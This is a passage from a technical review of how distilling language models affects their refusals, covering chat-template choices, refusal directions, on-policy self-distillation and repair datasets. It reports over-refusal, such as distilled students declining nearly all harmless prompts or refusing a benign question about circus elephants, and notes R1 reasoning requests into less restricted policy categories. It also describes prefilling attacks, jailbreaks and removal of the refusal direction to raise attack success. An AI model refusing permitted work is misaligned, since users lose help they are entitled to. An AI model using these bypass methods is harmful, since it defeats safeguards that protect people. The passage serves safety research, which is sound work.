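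*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later complicated this account by calculating separate directions for 11 types of refusal and finding that they differed. Safety refusals were more similar to each other than to refusals over missing abilities or unclear instructions. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the types seem to share a core.

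Recognizing harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

In a chat model, the instruction is followed by control tokens from the chat template, which mark the user's and assistant's turns. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal safety signal was much clearer at the tokens that open the assistant's turn than in the words of its answer. The format of the training data could therefore matter, because harmless examples in chat format contain the same control tokens on which refusal seems to depend, while examples in other formats mostly lack them.

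### Dolly with and without a chat template

Budathoki and colleagues tested the effect of format on logit distillation. They distilled Llama 8B into Llama 3B, Gemma 9B into Gemma 2B, and Qwen 7B into Qwen 3B, all of them instruct models. Each student trained with LoRA for eight passes over 11,435 of the roughly 15,000 examples in Dolly. Half of the loss came from Dolly's reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

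Budathoki and colleagues trained two copies of each student on the same examples, one using the student's own chat template and the other using plain headings for the instruction and the response. They tested both copies with the chat template, as a deployed assistant would normally use it. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and the HarmBench test used 1,600 prompts. The table gives the ASR on each, in percent. Utility is the average overlap between the student's answers and reference answers on four sets of ordinary tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

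| | Starting model | Trained without chat template | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma: HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma: utility | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama: SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama: HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama: utility | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen: SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen: HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
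| Qwen: utility | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

The chat template raised ASR in every comparison, but the size of the increase varied widely. Gemma's ASR more than tripled on SORRY-Bench, while Llama's rose by only 4 points there and by nearly 28 on HarmBench. No distilled student exceeded 6% on AdvBench, which consists mostly of blunt harmful requests, so a developer who tested only with AdvBench would have missed most of the damage.

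Students trained with the chat template also gained more in utility, though these gains may overstate how much more useful they became. Word-overlap scores rise when a student matches the length and style of the reference answers, and one of the four test sets was a held-out part of Dolly itself. On another test set, the open-ended Vicuna questions, all three students trained with the chat template scored 1 to 2 points below their starting models.

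Training without the chat template helps the student keep its refusals only when queries include the template. The next table gives the ASR on SORRY-Bench for the same models when the test prompts had no chat template.

| | Starting model | Trained without chat template | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 19.9 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama | 35.2 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen | 44.9 | 57.7 | 54.1 |

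All the students were much less safe than their starting models in this format, including those that had seemed nearly as safe as before with the template. Training had weakened those students' refusals too, but mainly in the format used for training. Refusals that hold up with the template are still useful to a company that hosts the model and controls the template. They offer less protection for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave the template out.

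Budathoki and colleagues also removed parts of the template, such as the markers that identify the speaker, during testing. No single part explained the loss in all three families.

### Is the student's template to blame?

Budathoki and colleagues tested whose chat template mattered by giving it to the teacher alone, the student alone, both, or neither. They concluded that the student's template was the main driver, but their results don't support that very well. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the two cases with the largest losses.

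| Who saw the chat template | Gemma: SORRY-Bench | Llama: HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, for comparison | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Neither | 19.2 | 29.8 |
| Teacher only | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Student only | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Both | 51.4 | 39.8 |

The student's template was not enough by itself to cause the damage. In the "student only" row, both students stayed within about 2 points of their starting models, and both were safer than when neither side used the template. Gemma's large loss appeared only when teacher and student both used it.

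When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma without a teacher, using only Dolly's reference answers in the chat template, its attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench reached 53.2%. So a matching teacher isn't necessary for refusals to weaken either. A teacher working in a different format seems to have prevented it.

The mismatched teacher's probabilities may have conflicted with the reference answers, so that the student changed less overall. Utility scores would help settle this, but the template comparison includes only safety scores. If the mismatched students also failed to improve at ordinary tasks, mixing formats merely weakened the training. If they improved as much as the others, mixing formats would be an unusually easy way to protect refusals, and worth trying to replicate.

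Llama's 29.8% in the "neither" row also looks odd. Without the chat template, fine-tuning on the reference answers alone gave 12.2% on the same test, and distillation with reverse KL instead of forward KL gave 12.6%. Mixing the two formats equally gave 23.1%, which is lower than using no chat template. The 29.8% may be a quirk of one training run, so it's weak evidence that distillation without a chat template harms Llama.

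The chat template's effect is less likely to be a fluke. It also appeared with reverse KL and when Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned larger models without a teacher. The 9B Gemma rose from 12.1% to 46.4% on SORRY-Bench with the chat template, but only to 12.6% without it.

### What happened to the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues then compared each student's refusal direction with that of its starting model using cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction didn't change. They also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along the direction. The table gives this distance as a percentage of the starting model's.

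| | Cosine, without chat template | Cosine, with chat template | Separation, without | Separation, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.99 | 0.53 | 96% | 48% |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.75 | 102% | 91% |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.54 | 93% | 70% |

Training with the chat template turned the direction much further, and Gemma, which lost the most on SORRY-Bench, also lost half of its separation. But the harmless prompts in this measurement came from Dolly, which the students had just trained on, and those trained with the chat template had seen it in the same format. Some of the apparent change in refusal may therefore be a change in how the students represent familiar questions. Harmless prompts from another source would avoid this problem.

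The direction also can't explain every loss. Llama trained without the template kept a cosine of 0.97 and its separation increased slightly, but its ASR on HarmBench more than doubled in the run described above.

In a small test of 40 harmful prompts, Budathoki and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the students trained with the chat template. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's ASR fell, but nine of its answers became repetitive or irrelevant, and the judge counted those as refusals. Adding the starting model's refusal direction to the students trained without the template lowered the ASR in all three families.

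These tests confirm that the direction affects refusal, but not that damage to it caused the losses. To show that, the researchers would need to add the original direction to the badly affected students and check that their refusals return and that they don't start refusing harmless requests.

### Do the teacher's probabilities make it worse?

Logit distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, may damage safety more than training on the teacher's text, even though the probabilities carry more information. *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, found that both methods can damage safety and that the degradation was 50% higher with logits, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite it in their o1-mini study. Their summary doesn't make clear whether that is a relative increase or a difference of 50 percentage points. The submission attributes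 the damage to greater uncertainty about individual tokens on safety prompts and to shifts in meaning.

Budathoki and colleagues' results only partly support this. The table compares students trained on just Dolly's reference answers with students that also learned from the teacher's probabilities, all with the chat template.

| | Reference answers only | With teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
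| Gemma: SORRY-Bench | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma: HarmBench | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: SORRY-Bench | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama: HarmBench | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen: SORRY-Bench | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen: HarmBench | 31.9 | 30.8 |

The teacher's probabilities made a large difference only for Llama on HarmBench, but with reverse KL that figure was 26.6%, much closer to the result without a teacher. People wrote the reference answers, so this isn't quite a comparison of logit and response-based distillation. A fair comparison would train one student on a teacher's written answers and another on the same teacher's probabilities for those answers. For now, the developer has little reason to reject logits on safety grounds, but no reason to expect them to protect refusals when all the prompts are harmless.

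### A medical model with little safety to lose

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) studied harmless data in a specialized field. They asked Meditron-7B, a medical model, 48,000 medical questions and used 25,000 of its answers to train Llama-3-8B with LoRA, at an estimated cost of $12. They then tested the models on 50 handwritten requests for dangerous medical help and on 5,000 prompts that another model had generated from those requests. They used Llama Guard to classify the answers.

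| | Unsafe answers, 50 prompts | Unsafe answers, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (starting model) | 46% | 47.7% |
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 48.9% |
| Student | 86% | 65.3% |

The larger test is strong evidence that the student became more harmful. The title's claim that distillation broke its safety alignment is less well supported, because the starting model had already failed to refuse 78% of the 50 prompts. Training may instead have taught that model to answer medical questions more directly. The teacher was not very safe either, so the student may also have copied some of the teacher's tendency to answer.

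Jahan and Sun report that the teacher itself refused all but 14% of the 50 prompts, yet gave unsafe answers to 66%. If both figures are right, the judge must have marked many refusals as unsafe, which casts doubt on the smaller test.

Jahan and Sun also found more unsafe answers after training on 10,000 examples (86%) than on 5,000 (76%), a difference of five prompts. To learn whether harmless medical answers weaken real refusals, someone would need to repeat the experiment with an instruct model that refuses most of these requests and add a control trained on a different subject.

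### Choosing a format and limiting the damage

A developer who hosts the student and always applies its chat template can consider training without the template. In Budathoki and colleagues' tests, students trained this way kept most of their refusals but scored about 4 to 7 points lower on utility than students trained with the template. They note that using different formats for training and deployment is unusual and that they tested it only on general instructions, so a developer distilling code or mathematics should try it on a small run first.

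Mixing formats is a reasonable compromise because it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) with very little loss of utility. When half of the examples used the chat template, Gemma's utility was 29.6, almost the full 30.2, and its ASR on SORRY-Bench was 38.9% rather than 51.4%. Llama's utility was 28.6 rather than 29.0, and its ASR on HarmBench was 23.1% rather than 39.8%. Budathoki and colleagues describe mixing as limited mitigation, which is fair for Gemma, since its ASR was still more than twice its original value.

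A lower learning rate and larger batches are also worth trying, although the student may learn the task more slowly. In the Llama student trained with the chat template, utility and attack success rate (ASR) both rose sharply early on, so stopping early won't necessarily avoid the damage. It makes sense to save several checkpoints and measure utility and ASR for each.

Adding safety examples to harmless data helps, but often only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the highest harmfulness score fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Beyond a few hundred examples, adding more of the same kind may mainly increase over-refusal.

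The starting model can also act as a second teacher. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses this method to repair a model after fine-tuning. The student learns from the probabilities of the original safety-trained model on harmful prompts and from the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks. A developer could route prompts the same way during the first distillation, but would have to run two teachers and collect harmful prompts. The paper reports that the original model's tendency to refuse largely survives a change of template. This won't hold for every model, since removing the chat template from Budathoki and colleagues' Llama starting model raised its ASR on HarmBench from 12.2% to 35.4%. The developer should therefore test the starting model in each format before using it as a safety teacher, then test the student in the same formats.

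## Choosing the objective: correcting the student's own answers

Most of the students described so far trained on text written by a teacher model or by the people who wrote Dolly's answers. This off-policy training can teach a student to open with a refusal, but it gives no practice at stopping once the student has begun to comply. On-policy distillation can supply that practice.

### What the teacher's text leaves out

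Suppose a teacher answers a request for malware with "I can't help with that." The student learns to predict each word of the refusal from the request and the teacher's preceding words. After many such examples, the student refuses 95 of 100 similar requests but begins its answers to the other five with "Sure, here are the steps." No training example contained a harmful request followed by those words, so what the student writes next depends on what it learned before distillation. The training loss doesn't reveal this problem because it measures predictions only on the teacher's text. More refusals from the teacher can make such openings rarer, but they don't directly train the student on how to continue after one.

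In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only corrects its next-token probabilities, so the training data includes the bad openings. Because the student keeps writing new answers throughout training, the corrections apply to its current mistakes.

The table shows one such correction, with invented figures. Three tokens could come next after the student has written "Sure, here are the steps."

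| Next token | Student | Teacher | Student after a forward-KL update | Student after a reverse-KL update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" (starts the list) | 90.0% | 20.0% | 78.7% | 86.6% |
| "However" (turns back) | 2.0% | 70.0% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| "Note" (adds a warning) | 8.0% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 10.8% |

With forward KL, an update changes each token's logit in proportion to $q(a \mid c) - p(a \mid c)$, which for "However" is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. Multiplying the old probability by $e^{0.68}$ gives 0.039, and dividing by the new total for the three tokens, 0.568, gives 7.0%. With reverse KL the change is

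$$p(a \mid c)\left[\log\frac{q(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)} + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)\right].$$

For "However" this is only 0.10, because the student's small probability multiplies everything else. Real training adjusts the weights rather than the logits, and repeats the correction over thousands of answers.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, derive both expressions and prove that reverse KL can be far slower at raising the probability of tokens the student rarely uses. They confirmed this on a coding task that required functions released after the student model. The student soon learned to name the right function with forward KL or an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, but learned much more slowly with reverse KL alone. Reverse KL could be similarly slow to teach a student to turn back from a harmful answer if the student almost never does so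 already, though the coding task didn't test that.

A method can be called "on-policy" without training on answers the student has just written. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, the repair method described earlier, gives an algorithm that trains on stored examples instead.

### A small teacher pretrained for safety

Shang and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy distillation from the same teacher, SafeLM-1.7B. SafeLM's developers had rewritten the moderately unsafe web pages in its pretraining data as safer text with more context, and the highly unsafe ones as refusal dialogues and educational articles. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, was the same size but had been pretrained on ordinary text.

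For each safety prompt, the on-policy student wrote two answers of up to 256 tokens, and the teacher scored the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. This correction made up 70% of the loss. The rest came from ordinary instruction and safety examples meant to preserve the student's abilities. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and measured its average attack success rate (ASR) on four sets of harmful prompts before and after this fine-tuning. They measured utility as average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

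| | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Increase (points) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (teacher) | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 27.42 |
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 11.58 | 48.00 |
| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 | 15.16 | 46.51 |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 48.20 |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 14.04 | 48.12 |

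Before the mathematics training, the on-policy and off-policy students looked equally safe. Afterwards, the off-policy student was slightly less safe than the one with ordinary safety training. A developer who tested only the freshly distilled models would have missed this difference. On-policy training wasn't enough by itself, since it gave no lasting benefit with the ordinary teacher.

The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of training on the student's own answers. The off-policy student trained with forward KL and the on-policy student with reverse KL, so the choice of divergence may explain part of the 10-point gap.

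The student didn't inherit SafeLM's low utility. SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it would have been a poor general teacher, but here it corrected only answers to safety prompts. When Shang and colleagues removed the ordinary examples for a 3B student, utility fell from 51.1% to 47.4% and the increase in ASR grew from 9.9 to 13.5 points.

The student's answer to one request, for a list of tools for collecting email addresses, changed during training. After 250 updates, the student apologized but then described some popular tools. By 500 updates, it refused without naming any.

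The larger Llama students needed an extra step because their tokenizers divide words differently from SafeLM's. For example, SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". Shang and colleagues grouped the tokens so that each comparison covered the same stretch of text.

| | ASR, ordinary safety training | ASR, on-policy from SafeLM | Utility, ordinary | Utility, on-policy |
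|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.55 → 18.74 | 1.70 → 11.57 | 51.29 | 51.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 → 16.66 | 0.44 → 11.86 | 52.08 | 54.51 |

The grouping was essential for the 3B student. Matching tokens by position alone led to an attack success rate of 23.58% after fine-tuning, which was worse than with ordinary safety training.

The 8B result is less convincing than it looks from the average, because nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark, TDC, where the ASR after fine-tuning was 10% instead of 28%. On JailbreakBench, the distilled student did slightly worse, with an ASR of 18% instead of 15%.

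The protection is also limited when the later training data include harmful examples. With 10% harmful examples mixed into the mathematics data, the on-policy 1.7B student had an ASR of 51.0% on a separate test, compared with 57.4% for ordinary safety training. At 20% or more, the advantage disappeared, although SafeLM itself stayed much safer. Shang and colleagues tested only one safety-pretrained teacher and no student larger than 8B, so it's unclear how well the method would work for a large model.

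### When the student is its own teacher

Few developers have a safety-pretrained teacher, and proprietary teachers usually don't expose the probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. Self-distillation avoids both problems by using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and adding extra information to its prompt. Zhao, Xie and colleagues developed the on-policy version for reasoning in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, where the extra information can be a correct solution. For safety, the extra information is an instruction to refuse. The student's prompt doesn't include this instruction, so training has to build the behavior into the student's weights.

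Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested whether this could reduce the safety tax, the reasoning ability models often lose in safety training. On harmful prompts, they told the teacher that its "only allowed action is to refuse". On harmless prompts, they told it not to refuse.

Fu and colleagues mainly compared their method with *ThinkSafe* (2026), an off-policy form of self-distillation. The model writes refusals under a similar instruction, a classifier removes unsafe ones, and the model trains on the rest. Fu and colleagues also trained models on SafeChain, a set of answers from the 70B R1 student. The table gives results for two R1 students, in percent. ASR is the average over three benchmarks, the harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak, and reasoning is average accuracy on five mathematics, science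 and coding tests.

| | Before | SafeChain | Off-policy self-distillation | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: ASR | 73.3 | 51.1 | 42.0 | 32.3 |
| 1.5B: harmless prompts refused | 0.5 | 3.0 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| 1.5B: reasoning | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| 8B: ASR | 54.8 | 34.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 8B: harmless prompts refused | 0.5 | 1.6 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| 8B: reasoning | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

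The 1.5B student kept almost all of its reasoning ability, but it still answered about a third of the harmful prompts. For the 8B student, on-policy training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 1.3 points more than off-policy training. For Qwen3-8B, the ASR was slightly higher after on-policy training (1.9%) than after off-policy training (1.1%). On-policy training therefore had a clear safety advantage only in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Even among these, it made Qwen3-1.7B refuse 20.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 7.6% after off-policy training.

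As with SafeLM, the comparison varied several things at once. The off-policy students learned from text alone, while the on-policy students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Only the on-policy teacher had the instruction not to refuse harmless prompts, which may explain some of the difference in over-refusal.

The jailbreak results better fit the idea of correcting the student's own mistakes. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and the model continues it, much as in the malware example. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for this and three other attacks on the R1 students.

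| | 1.5B, off-policy | 1.5B, on-policy | 8B, off-policy | 8B, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled openings | 14.3 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 9.6 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 26.1 | 31.5 | 10.8 | 20.9 |
| Prompts another model keeps revising | 34.8 | 25.8 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

On-policy training greatly reduced the success of prefilled openings, but it made both students more vulnerable to jailbreaks written by people. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher's corrections were largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about 30. So the students may have learned mainly to recover from a bad opening, which helps less when a long, misleading prompt makes the request look acceptable.

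The student learns nothing unless the instruction changes the teacher's behavior. To choose an instruction, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidates turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a test with little training data on the 1.5B R1 model, a mild instruction did this for 9% of prompts, and the trained student's attack success rate on HarmBench was 75.8%. The strictest instruction did it for 54% of prompts, and the attack success rate was 34.7%. Refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts also rose, from 4.1% to 16.5% in this model and from 0.3% to 23.5% in Qwen3-0.6B, although the paper states that over-refusal didn't rise with stronger instructions.

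The strictest instruction worked on 78% of prompts for Qwen3-0.6B but only 54% for the R1 student. Self-distillation can strengthen refusals that a model already produces when instructed, so it is less useful for a student that produces fewer of them.

### Corrections that come too late

A teacher can't correct a student's harmful answer if the teacher would continue it too. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tested this by having the teacher, under a refusal instruction, finish answers the student had started. The longer the student's unsafe opening, the less often the teacher brought the answer back to safety. Late in an unsafe answer, the teacher's probabilities may even train the student to keep complying.

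Liu and colleagues therefore began with answers of 128 tokens and allowed 1,024 once the teacher could rescue at least 75% of answers at that length. With Qwen3-1.7B, this schedule gave an ASR of 13.9%, compared with 19.7%, 14.9% and 17.2% for fixed limits of 32, 512 and 1,024 tokens. A limit that is too short seems to harm safety at least as much as one that is too long, though the differences between the longer settings are small.

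The refusal instruction also changes the teacher's wording in ways unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, and Liu and colleagues classed 71% of those tokens as irrelevant, including punctuation and common words. Their method trains only on tokens where the teacher's text changes course, discusses the user's intent or names a risk. The table compares this method with other forms of self-distillation on the 7B R1 student.

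| | ASR (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.8 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
| Off-policy (*ThinkSafe*) | 29.6 | 4.2 | 64.8 |
| On-policy, standard version | 24.4 | 5.4 | 66.1 |
| On-policy, Fu and colleagues' method | 6.6 | 12.6 | 65.7 |
| On-policy, selected tokens | 3.9 | 14.6 | 66.7 |

Training on only selected tokens, fewer than four per answer on average, preserved reasoning well. But every reduction in ASR in this table comes with more refusals of harmless prompts, so some of the added safety may be general caution.

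Training on the supposedly irrelevant tokens also made the student safer. Qwen3-1.7B's attack success rate was 45.6% before training. It fell to 20.7% after training only on positions where student and teacher already had the same top choice, and to 22.0% after training only on the tokens where the teacher turned back. The second approach used far fewer tokens, so selection is efficient, but the line between safety and style is less clear than the method assumes.

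In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) limited the correction to 50 vocabulary entries and trained on 100 harmful prompts. They made the teacher by adding the refusal direction to the student's activations, so that it refused every request. The average attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B. Both models kept their general ability. Because the teacher also refuses harmless requests, anyone using this method should check over-refusal separately.

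### Safe answers that say less

Correcting a student's own answers can still make it less useful if the teacher's safe answers are poor. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a written safety constitution and distilled it into Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text. The student's score on one safety benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But when a judge compared the student's answers with the starting model's for helpfulness, the student's win rate was only 25%, where 50% would mean no change.

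The distilled model's answers were shorter and more formulaic than the starting model's. When asked about training circus elephants, the starting model described the techniques and explained why animal welfare groups condemn them. The distilled model refused to help, then briefly called the training cruel and offered to discuss sanctuaries.

The student's answers shared few words with the constitution, so the student wasn't copying it. Instead, the constitution had made the teacher terse and cautious, and reverse KL then pushed the student away from anything the teacher was unlikely to write. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back to 46% but removed almost all the safety gain.

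Wen and colleagues explain the tradeoff geometrically. If safety and expressiveness correspond to directions in the model's representations that aren't at right angles, training that moves the model along one also moves it along the other. This shows how expressiveness could be lost, but the derivation assumes the safety pressure dominates training.

They propose training the teacher on a mixture of constitution-guided answers and fuller, more expressive ones before starting on-policy distillation. They report better safety and helpfulness than the alternatives they tested. A developer can catch the original problem by reading a sample of answers and tracking their length, since the attack success rate can improve even as explanations disappear from the answers.

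### Scoring whole answers causes over-refusal

The methods above compare student and teacher one token at a time. A sequence-level objective instead gives the whole answer one score, based on how probable it is under each model. Both kinds of objective reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly, but Strauss and colleagues show that they can behave very differently before the student gets there.

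When the sequence-level objective adjusts a token, it also takes into account how much the two models disagree about everything that could follow. The effect is the same as training token by token with reverse KL toward an altered teacher whose probabilities are proportional to

$$q(a \mid c)\, e^{-D_a},$$

where $D_a$ is the reverse KL between the two models' possible continuations after token $a$. Suppose the teacher opens its answer to a harmless request with a refusal 17.5% of the time and with help 82.5% of the time. Refusals are short and formulaic, so let $D_a$ be 1 after a refusal and 6 after a helpful opening. The altered probability of refusing is then

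$$\frac{0.175\, e^{-1}}{0.175\, e^{-1} + 0.825\, e^{-6}} \approx 97\%.$$

These values of $D_a$ are invented, but the real result was similar. Strauss and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B using 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless prompts. The student trained with the sequence-level objective refused nearly all of them. Token-level objectives moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's on both kinds of prompt. They saw the same over-refusal when they distilled Gemma 3 27B into Gemma 3 4B.

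The pull toward refusal should weaken as the student learns to match the teacher's helpful answers, but that could take a very long time. In a simplified path-finding problem with paths of length $L$, Strauss and colleagues proved that the sequence-level objective needs a number of updates exponential in $L^2$, while token-level objectives need only about $L \log L$. Token-level training is therefore the safer default when the data mix harmful and harmless prompts.

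### Settings worth testing first

*PolicyAlign* (2026) recommends reverse KL as the divergence, arguing that safety training should steer the student away from answers that break the policy and needn't reproduce everything the teacher might say. Fu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-0.6B only partly supports this. Forward KL gave an ASR of 11.8% and over-refusal of 10.3%, reverse KL gave 13.6% and 8.5%, and an equal mix gave 15.4% and 6.4%. None beat another on both measures. An equal mix is a reasonable place to start, because it refused the fewest harmless prompts and, according to Strauss and colleagues' analysis, doesn't share reverse KL's slowness with rare tokens.

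All of these settings are provisional for large models. Fu and colleagues tested no model above 8B, Wen and colleagues saw the loss of helpfulness in a 4B model, and the students that refused nearly everything had 1.7B and 4B parameters. Liu and colleagues tested larger models, and reported that their method also beat full-token distillation in models up to 32B.

Two extra tests are worth running on any student trained this way. The first is to supply the opening words of a harmful answer and check whether the student stops and refuses to continue. The second is to fine-tune a copy of the student on a harmless task, such as grade-school mathematics, and then repeat the safety tests. The on-policy and off-policy students trained from SafeLM showed different safety results only after this kind of fine-tuning.

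## Restoring refusals after distillation

A developer can restore refusals in a distilled student by fine-tuning it again on harmful requests paired with safe responses. For a reasoning model, each response usually includes a trace in which the model recognizes the danger before declining. Researchers have tried this mostly on DeepSeek's R1 students, whose refusals are weak. Less than an hour of training can make these students refuse nearly every plainly harmful request, but many of the students then refuse a lot of harmless requests too.

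### Why the examples include reasoning

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two R1 students on the same 40,000 prompts with two sets of responses. One set, also called SafeChain, had reasoning traces and answers from the 70B R1 student. The other had short answers from GPT-3.5. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT and the scores on a mathematics test and a coding test, all in percent.

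| | ASR | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before repair | 63.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| 7B, short answers | 4.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 46.6 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| 8B, before repair | 53.4 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| 8B, short answers | 1.9 | 70.0 | 17.4 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 37.7 | 83.2 | 40.5 |

Training on the short answers made both students very safe but removed more than half of their coding ability, probably by teaching them to stop reasoning. Skipping the reasoning is enough to make these students safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced the untrained 8B student to start with an empty reasoning trace, its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 53.4% to 0.3%. This student came from a base model, so it may have learned to refuse from the examples in R1's data that contain no reasoning. Writing a trace often leads it to comply instead.

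A small set of refusals without reasoning traces works less well. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) repaired R1 students with 1,000 examples, then repeated the training with the traces removed. The average attack success rate (ASR) for the 1.5B student was 9.7% with traces and 45.9% without, and for the 8B student it was 5.4% and 10.5%. The reverse held for ordinary instruct models, which don't normally write traces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 8.6% with traces and 2.3% without. Repair examples should therefore have the same format as the model's usual responses.

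### How R1 can teach refusals

R1's reasoning traces frequently include the risks of harmful requests, so it may be a better teacher than its frequent compliance with them suggests. In one example, a user asks how to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1's trace includes the possibilities that this is illegal and that the event is a protest. R1 then recommends encrypted messages and private invitations.

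*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) concluded that R1 could recognize danger but lacked instructions for responding to it. The researchers told R1 to look for illegal or unethical risks, to refuse explicitly if the risk was very apparent, and otherwise to follow the request. The teacher's default behavior matters less here than how it behaves under a good instruction. They discarded every response without a clear refusal, which left responses to 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks.

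STAR-1 gave R1 more detailed guidance, following deliberative alignment. It started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and R1 saw the written policy for the relevant category while it wrote its trace and answer. GPT-4o then scored each response for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and STAR-1 cut these to 1,000 by thinning out the most common categories and sources.

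RealSafe-R1 avoided such policies because R1 sometimes got around them by reasoning that a harmful request belonged in a less restricted category. STAR-1 reduces this risk by having GPT-4o choose the category and check the reasoning.

SafeChain's filter was much less selective about quality. The 70B R1 student, acting as the teacher, answered each of 50,000 prompts five times, apparently with no added safety instruction. Jiang and colleagues kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classified all five answers as safe, then picked one answer at random. If the teacher answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of being kept ($0.9^5$). If the teacher does so 50% of the time, the chance is 3%. The remaining harmful prompts are therefore mostly ones the teacher already handled well, which may explain why SafeChain improved safety so little.

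Wang and colleagues compared the two datasets on the 7B student, whose average ASR was 54.6% before repair.

| Training data | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 32.9 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 29.4 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples with middling scores | 16.1 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples with top scores | 6.7 |

The number of refusals can't explain STAR-1's advantage, since the full SafeChain set has about 18,000 harmful prompts. But the teachers differed as well as the instructions, so the written policies may not be the only cause.

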